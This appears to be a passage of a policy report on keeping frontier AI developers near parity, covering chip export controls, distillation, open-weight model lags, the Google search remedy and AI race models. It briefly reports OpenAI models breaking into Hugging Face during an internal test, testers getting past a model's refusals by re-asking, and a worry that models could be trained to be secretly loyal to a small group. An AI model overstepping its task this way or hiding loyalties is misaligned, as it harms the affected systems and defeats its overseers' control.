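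Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. Anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, the average age of Moonshot's latest model would rise from about three months to at least six.

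Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the sources said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the same source attributed part of the existing delay to American companies' defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The delay is therefore not clear evidence of the effect of chip controls, and a company that has fallen behind for other reasons may blame them.

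### Ways round the controls

Smuggled chips appear to supply a large part of the compute in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total compute. Trade statistics also support the view that smuggling is widespread. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

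Rental may have mattered even more, but nobody has a good count. The post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the low figure matches Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres.

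The November rule is meant to close this route, and early signs suggest it has reduced demand. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips also fell by 7% in November, though rental prices can fall for other reasons. If American developers take over the capacity, the rule will widen the gap by increasing their compute as well as reducing that of Chinese developers.

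Chinese-made chips are a much smaller source for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

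Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*), 7% as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Poor software is another obstacle, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years.

Still, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips run popular models and have begun to train some. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If true, this would prove that such training is possible, but not that China can make enough chips to keep up.

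More efficient training helps everyone who learns the method. Z.AI says that its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times its size. Such gains narrow the gap only while American developers cannot copy them. Distillation helps Chinese developers in particular, but outsiders do not know by how much.

### Would tighter controls preserve the lead?

Anthropic argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, overseas compute rental and distillation. It cites a study projecting that stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China. In Anthropic's view, an advantage in compute also leads to an advantage in algorithms. It adds that a clear lead would let democracies set the rules for AI and give developers more time for safety work.

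Compute alone would not produce a lead that long. In the simple formula, with efficiency doubling every eight months, an 11-fold compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months, and a 24-month lead would need a 72-fold advantage. The upper end of Anthropic's range therefore requires that methods stop spreading, or that AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to pull away. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because the controls restrict its competitors.

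Critics reply that controls encourage China to build its own supply chain. CNAS, which supports controls on China, warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and strengthen alternatives to American technology. China's main chip investment fund has received close to $100 billion. If China builds that supply chain, the United States will have given up both the chip sales and its ability to ration the chips.

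The timing does not clearly support this argument. Anthropic points out that China launched its largest chip programmes years before the controls, and that the cloud executive rejected the idea that buying American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. But the controls may still have sped up existing programmes. In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that domestic companies had largely overcome the American controls (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). Epoch AI's production estimates suggest this claim was premature. Substitution seems to be a long-term drawback of the controls that has not yet cancelled their effect.

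The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the sale would also more than double China's stock of computing power.

Another objection is that controls could make conflict more likely. A government that expects to fall permanently behind in a decisive technology has a reason to act before the gap grows, by sabotage or by force. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which adds to the danger. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States, which should make a war over Taiwan less attractive to China. But the more chips the controls deny China, the less it would lose from such a war. Anthropic has the opposite worry,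 that a close race would push both countries to release models without enough testing. After four years of controls, it is still unclear which danger is greater.

### What this implies for a rule meant to equalise

Rationing compute constrains developers even when they have government support and strong reasons to evade the limits, but the effect is modest. By the same formula, OpenAI's 2.8-fold compute advantage over SpaceXAI is worth about six months, and its 46% advantage over Anthropic is worth about two months. Equal compute rations could remove lags of about those sizes.

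A ration also has to be updated as the technology improves. If efficiency doubles every eight months, the 760 H100s that a Chinese company may rent without a licence will do in two years what would take about 6,000 today. A fixed limit therefore does not stop progress, though it can still preserve a difference between those it covers and those it doesn't. The rental gap stayed open for four years after the first controls, long enough for several generations of models.

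The United States can impose these limits without China's consent because American companies design the leading chips and a few allied companies make the equipment to produce them. That power lasts only until China has an adequate substitute, which Epoch AI's figures put at 2028 or later. Even while it has this power, the US government cannot measure how much compute China is getting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs cloud companies to identify their customers before it can enforce its existing policies.

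A rule to equalise American developers would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the developers and most of their data centres are within reach of American law. But export controls would not give the government authority to impose such a rule, because chips that stay in the country are not exports. The government would also have to restrain its own leading companies, and if it did so alone, their lead over China would shrink.

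## Open weights, distillation and compelled sharing: access as a lever

A developer can close a gap by using what its rivals have already built. It can download another company's model, train its own model on the answers of one it can only query, or obtain data that a court orders a dominant company to share. Models and data can be copied, so access helps a follower without depriving the leader of them, though it can reduce what the leader earns.

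### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests through an interface called an API. Open weights limit how far a developer can fall behind, because it can start from the best open model instead of its own weaker one. That limit depends on the gap between the best open model and the best closed one.

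Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, the ECI, from January to May 2026. In April, for example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released the closed GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025.

The lag is longer in some areas. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Another analysis, covering 17 benchmarks, put open models eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, and four to six months behind on public ones.

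| Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, open model not clearly worse than the closed one | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| ECI, open model's score higher than the closed one's | January to May 2026 | 6 |
| Public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Cyber capability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 |

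### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores many times from random redraws of the benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the redraws. The lag is four months under this lenient test, but six if the open model must have a higher score. The size of the gap also suggests the longer lag, because 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year.

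Private benchmarks are harder to game than public ones. A developer can practise on public questions, or fail to remove them from its training data, and its scores then overstate how well the model handles new problems. But two problems with private tests make open models look further behind than they are. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the score. Some closed developers have also had access to questions from supposedly private tests.

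The lag also depends on when it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, just because another 29 days had passed. An open model is closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, so lags measured on release days are lower than averages over time.

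The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the best open model would therefore be about six months behind the frontier instead of about three. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make every lag longer.

Whether the gap is closing is disputed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models take to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

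However, the frontier keeps moving while open models catch up to the first model of an era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, which measures the gap to the moving frontier, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and then grew. Cloutier and colleagues also say they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though the open Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

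Open models have come close to first place without taking it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index when Moonshot began selling access to it in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Six weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 368 points to 337 on the index Raschka used.

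### Who pays for open models

Training a model costs the same whether or not the developer gives it away, so a developer that does has to recover the money elsewhere. Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on its cloud. Moonshot sells access to its models directly. It charged for Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, for 12 days before publishing the weights.

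Once a model's weights are public, other companies can sell the same service without having paid for the training. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. That is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March 2026. The hosts' revenue does not pay for the next open model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability.

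A developer can stop publishing weights at any time. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the ECI, well above Kimi K2.6 and almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag of open-weight models that month would have been roughly half as long. Alibaba has also kept some of its stronger models closed, including Qwen3-Max.

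Developers are most likely to stop releasing open weights if they run short of money, or if they get close enough to the frontier to charge frontier prices. The second possibility is a problem for parity because the developers whose open models help others most would also gain most by closing them. No rule obliges Moonshot or Z.AI to keep publishing, so the floor that open models provide depends on a few companies' business plans.

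### How distillation works

A developer that can't download a model can still learn from its answers. In distillation, the developer sends a large set of questions to a stronger model, throws out answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model to produce the rest. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model learns those as well. OpenAI and some of its rivals therefore show users only a summary of their models' reasoning.

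Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, which the leading American developers forbid in their terms of service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax.

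Data on that scale is cheap compared with original research. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would cost about $640,000 at the October price of Claude Opus 5.5 implied by Willison's comparison. Answers ten times as long would cost $6.4 million. The follower must still pay for its own training run, but it avoids much of the cost of learning what good answers look like.

### Restricting distillation

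American companies responded by looking for signs of distillation, such as many accounts sending similar questions at high volume, and closing those accounts. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around its defences. In April, the White House's science office accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and said the government would share information about such campaigns with American developers.

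Distillation is difficult to stop without also inconveniencing customers, because a follower's questions look much like theirs. A follower can also spread its requests across resellers, or train on answers that ordinary users have posted online.

The restrictions had no obvious effect on the lag in 2026. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in the summer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences improved, and one of The Business Times's anonymous sources partly blamed those defences for the delay to Z.AI's next model. If much of the progress in Chinese models comes from distillation, the restrictions' effect should become visible in 2027.

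### Close behind, but behind

A follower that relies on distillation alone can stay close to the leader, but it cannot reach parity or overtake the leader without doing its own research. It cannot copy a model until the leader lets people use it, and it then needs time to collect answers and train on them. If that takes four months, the follower stays four months behind for as long as the leader keeps improving.

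Copying also reduces the reward for being first. Suppose a new model costs $3 billion to develop and earns an extra $500 million a month until a rival matches it. The developer makes a $3 billion profit if rivals take 12 months, breaks even if they take six, and loses $1 billion if they take four. A developer that expects to be copied quickly might spend less on research, or keep its best models for internal use, where outsiders can't query them.

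A similar problem arises when baseball clubs share revenue, since each gets less of the benefit of its own success. But competition can also push a leader to work faster, because it will lose its lead sooner if it stands still. So far the second effect seems to have been stronger. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with 120 days in the previous one and 213 in the first. But demand for AI was also growing very fast, which would have encouraged investment with or without copying.

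### The Google search remedy

Competition law can force a company to share what it would prefer to keep. The main example involving AI developers is the American government's case against Google, which began in 2020. In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, describes the final judgment of December 2025, which runs for six years.

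| Google must provide | Google may keep |
|---|---|
| Limited data about the pages in its search index | Its algorithms and details of how it ranks pages |
| Defined sets of data on how people use its search engine | Its trained models |
| Search results and text ads for rivals to show their own users, for five years | Its advertising data |

The index data includes the address of each page, when Google first and last visited it, and a score for how likely it is to be spam, according to Particle News' *Google seeks stay of court-ordered search data sharing*. A rival could use this to decide which pages to collect, without first searching the whole web. It could show Google's results to its users in the meantime, but it is not allowed to train language models on them.

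Only a "qualified competitor" can get the data. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* lists the conditions: the company must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, present a credible plan to compete in search or search advertising, and pose no security risk to the United States. AI companies with such a plan can qualify. Reuters (2026) reports that Google objected to sharing data with AI companies such as OpenAI. The national-security condition would probably exclude Chinese developers.

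The remedy addresses one advantage, search data, which helps an AI assistant find current information but doesn't supply chips or better training methods. It could still affect parity through revenue, because an assistant that answers searches well attracts users who might otherwise stay with Google. The judgment also covers Google's assistant, Gemini. Google cannot, for example, require a phone maker to use one of its products in order to get another, and contracts that make its search engine the default must end after a year.

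The process has been slow. In January 2026 Google asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing while it appealed, arguing that it could not recover trade secrets once rivals had seen them. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta refused in May because sharing was "still months away" and so could not yet cause harm. The government must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, and Google can then ask again for a suspension.

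Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law. The government has also appealed, seeking a stricter remedy that would stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). A group of states argues that Google otherwise remains free to buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The government and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

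The case began in 2020, when generative AI was virtually absent from the search market, and Mehta ruled on the stay more than five years later. A court can compel sharing only after finding past misconduct, so this remedy is poorly suited to a field where a lead lasts months.

### European cases on access to platforms

European regulators can act earlier, because the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms without requiring proof that they broke competition law. In January 2026 the European Commission opened two proceedings to specify what the act requires of Google. One concerns whether rival assistants should have equally good access to the Android features that Gemini can use. The other concerns Google's duty to share search data, including whether AI chatbot providers are eligible to receive it.

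The Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta, which had changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants other than its own from WhatsApp's business service. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms that month. In February 2026 the Commission said it intended to impose a temporary order of its own. Meta then offered to let rival assistants back onto the service in Europe for 12 months, for a fee.

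These cases are about reaching customers, which might help a smaller developer earn enough to buy more compute but would not give it a better model. Meta's offer shows that a company can comply with a demand for access and still set a price that keeps rivals away, so a regulator has to watch the price as well.

### How a mandate can backfire

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this kind of response mathematically. In its model, an established developer licenses its AI model to another company, the deployer, which adapts it for users. A rival developer enters in the second period, and the deployer can then switch. The established developer chooses its fee and how open to be. Openness covers documentation and tools as well as weights.

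Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but some of what it publishes makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt too. The deployer also learns by using the first model, and in the basic version of the analysis that experience is useless with any other. The developer's best strategy depends on how strong this learning is:

| Strategy | Learning | Fee | Openness | Deployer in the second period |
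|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Weak | High | Full | Switches to the rival |
| Defend | Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Dominate | Strongest | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend | Stays |

Suppose a government requires full openness from a developer that would have chosen Dominate. The developer would have kept its fee low to retain the deployer, but full openness makes the rival so attractive that the deployer will leave anyway. The developer therefore raises its fee to earn what it can in the first period. If the requirement lowers the deployer's adaptation cost from 5 to 4 but the fee rises from 2 to 5, the deployer's total cost rises from 7 to 9, and it does less with the model.

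Society is worse off if that early loss exceeds the later gain from a rival model that is easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. Outside the trap, the requirement does no harm and may help. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience carries over to other models.

Subsidies can go wrong in a similar way. A small payment to the deployer for each use can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the payment and become less open.

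The analysis holds AI model quality fixed, so it cannot show whether forced openness would slow the leader's research or help a rival overtake it. It does imply that a mandate should limit the price as well as require access, and that a mandate is safest where customers can easily move their work between models.

### Does wider access spread dangerous capability?

The main objection to using access to maintain parity is that it's hard to limit that access to responsible competitors. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of two leading open models from 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model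 released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

Closed developers can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw a model. None of this is possible once people have downloaded the weights, and users can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Cost is little protection either. One full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

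Later evidence is more worrying. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone with the weights could try the same thing.

AISI regards the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. This conflicts directly with parity, because a rule that cut the lag from six months to two would bring competitors closer together but give defenders four fewer months to prepare.

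Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help prevent millions more.

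Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls that overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences. The speed of repair therefore matters more than whether both sides have the same model. A large software company may gain from open weights, but an organisation that takes months to install updates probably loses.

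Another reply is that restriction no longer works. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open models have advanced too far for anyone to keep these capabilities in trusted hands. This is true of capabilities that open models already have, but overstated for those at the frontier. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, so keeping those models closed still delays wider access to their capabilities somewhat.

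The objection is much weaker when a model is shared only with selected rivals. Google's search data goes only to companies that pass security checks, and a government could likewise require a leading developer to license a model to a few vetted competitors, who could build on it without the public getting the weights. Each copy would still be another target for thieves, and the government would have to decide which competitors qualified.

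## Fewer or more frontier projects: mergers, a multinational entrant and racing

Besides changing each frontier developer's resources, a government can change how many developers there are, by letting companies merge or by paying for a new competitor. The main argument for having fewer is that developers with close rivals may skip precautions to stay ahead, while the main one for having several is that a project without rivals would hold too much power.

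### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Several later models build on it. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

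All teams have the same enmity, e, towards one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose the teams can see one another's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as:

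(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (s = Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the top two teams are exactly equal, the winner takes no precautions.

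More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are then likely to be closer. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1). These are the chances of disaster at the highest enmity, from the paper's formulas:

| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
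| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

A higher μ means ability matters more than cutting corners, which lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

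When capabilities are visible, the danger depends only on the gap between the top two teams. Removing the third team would therefore not change it, and merging the second and third might increase it by giving the leader a closer rival.

The effect of a merger on parity also depends on who merges. On the adjusted Herfindahl scale, where 0 means equal shares, the five largest American developers scored 0.03 for compute at the end of 2025. Combining the chips of the two smallest, Meta and SpaceXAI, would have lowered the score to 0.01, while combining those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have raised it to 0.16. The ordinary Herfindahl index would have risen from 0.22 in both cases, to 0.25 for the first merger and 0.37 for the second, so a regulator that relied on it might block a merger that made the field more equal.

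### How the results depend on the assumptions

The visible-capability result is so stark partly because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a probability. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, the first wins with probability:

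P = exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Letting states see each other's capability, rather than only their own, makes the race riskier only when m is high. Otherwise, the risk avoided when states discover they are far apart, and so compete less, outweighs the risk added when they discover they are close.

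The frontier AI race has not looked very decisive so far, since several companies have taken turns in the lead and the others have kept their customers. But if AI sped up AI research enough to make a small lead permanent, the race would become much more decisive. That possibility makes people want parity, but it is also the situation in which near-equality would be most dangerous.

A follower can also take dangerous risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, the follower deploys the technology while it is still unsafe, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. If the rivals are less hostile or the follower is weak, it waits to deploy the technology until it has caught up. Parity is therefore safer only when the rivals are very hostile and the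 follower is already close.

One experiment supports the concern about followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A simple game is weak evidence about companies with boards, regulators and reputations, but the race model leaves out this behaviour because the weaker team never wins in its visible-capability case.

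### How the number of developers affects risk

In two models from 2026, more developers usually means more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster, and it would give up its own chance of winning.

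Giving each firm more compute can reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each spends some of the extra compute on safety, but it increases the risk when there are many.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attached numbers to the effect. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. An earlier arrival improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster at any lab destroys the value of them all. Delay gives safety research more time. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of disaster, by at least:

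Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term rises with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second rises because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With Gan's numbers, the required cut is 0.0025 for a single lab, 0.050 for two, 0.083 for three and 0.106 for four.

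| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Months to reach AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The direction of these results is more informative than the percentages. Gan assumed the 75% risk for three labs, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would use half their compute for research. When Gan assumed a 25% risk for three labs instead, a rule setting one common pace would lower it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main version. The model also ignores income from customers. When there are four or five labs in the model, they use all their compute for research and safety and have none left to sell, which no company that depends on revenue could afford.

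In the model, parity alone does not remove the incentive to race, because the leader can still be overtaken. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could gain a lead, and they would all slow to the pace of a single lab. Open-weight models don't remove the incentive to race either, since they arrive months after the closed models they match.

### Can close rivals restrain themselves?

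Two firms may be able to hold back without a regulator. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Both race if the risk is low, but they can keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

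For example, suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced at full speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as the firms can. If they slowed to match it, their profits would grow by 5% a year. Both would then be better off slowing down if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5% a year. They may still race, because either could gain more by speeding up alone.

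In the cooperative outcome, a firm that is behind develops at full speed while the leader may pause, so the leader's restraint helps produce parity. Cooperation is harder if firms can hide unreleased models, because one firm can then build a larger lead before the other responds. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models.

The companies' own behaviour is mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no lab can responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Close competition did not prevent OpenAI from pausing parts of its frontier development, but the pause followed a public failure in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

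### One Western project or several?

These models leave out the danger of giving one project too much power, so they are bound to favour consolidation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, weighs both this danger and that of racing. It leans against a single project but stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain.

A merged project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also be under less pressure to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably work more closely with the US government, which would remove another independent centre of power. Forethought fears that a small group could use such a project to stage a coup. They might, for instance, train its models to be secretly loyal to them, and outsiders would be less likely to find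 out.

A merger would end racing between Western companies, but Forethought expects the benefit to be limited. Regulation could also restrain separate projects, and competition can sometimes improve safety because companies examine one another's models and want to look responsible.

A merger's effect on competition with China is harder to predict. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI. By the rough formula used for export controls, pooling that compute would add about seven months to the American lead. The United States could spend that time on safety. But China might combine its own projects or try harder to steal the American models, and bureaucracy could slow the merged project. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause development.

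Merging projects could also either improve or weaken security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get more government help, but it would attract more serious attacks.

Other supporters of multipolar AI argue that power corrupts partly because it frees people from having to cooperate. A project that dominates everyone else, even one that started with good intentions, loses the reasons to behave well that come from needing customers, allies and public consent. If several projects had similar strength, each would still need others' cooperation. One objection is that three or four companies could collude, and would still hold far more power than everyone else.

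Supporters also say that several independently designed AIs could check one another. Suppose each project has a 20% chance of producing a dangerously misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. With five independent projects, the chance of at least one such AI rises to 67%, but the chance that all five are misaligned is only 0.03%. Five projects are safer than one if the aligned AIs can contain a misaligned one, but more dangerous if a single misaligned AI is enough for disaster. Developers use similar methods, so their AIs may well fail together, which weakens the case for relying on diversity.

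Forethought lists several ways it could be wrong, including that regulation might fail to control racing and that China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. The second looks more plausible after four years of export controls. The case for a merger also depends on how large the accident risk is. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, so by its estimate a merger could lower that risk by less than ten percentage points. In Gan's main example, going from three labs to one lowers it by 69 percentage points. People who accept numbers like Gan's could reasonably choose one project even if they share Forethought's fears about power.

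Forethought also suggests ways to limit a leader without merging all the projects. A government could require the leading project to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. By the same formula, such a model would be about 13 months behind the best one. Open-weight models are already closer than that, so the rule would do little today, but it would matter if one developer began to get much further ahead.

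### A frontier project for middle powers

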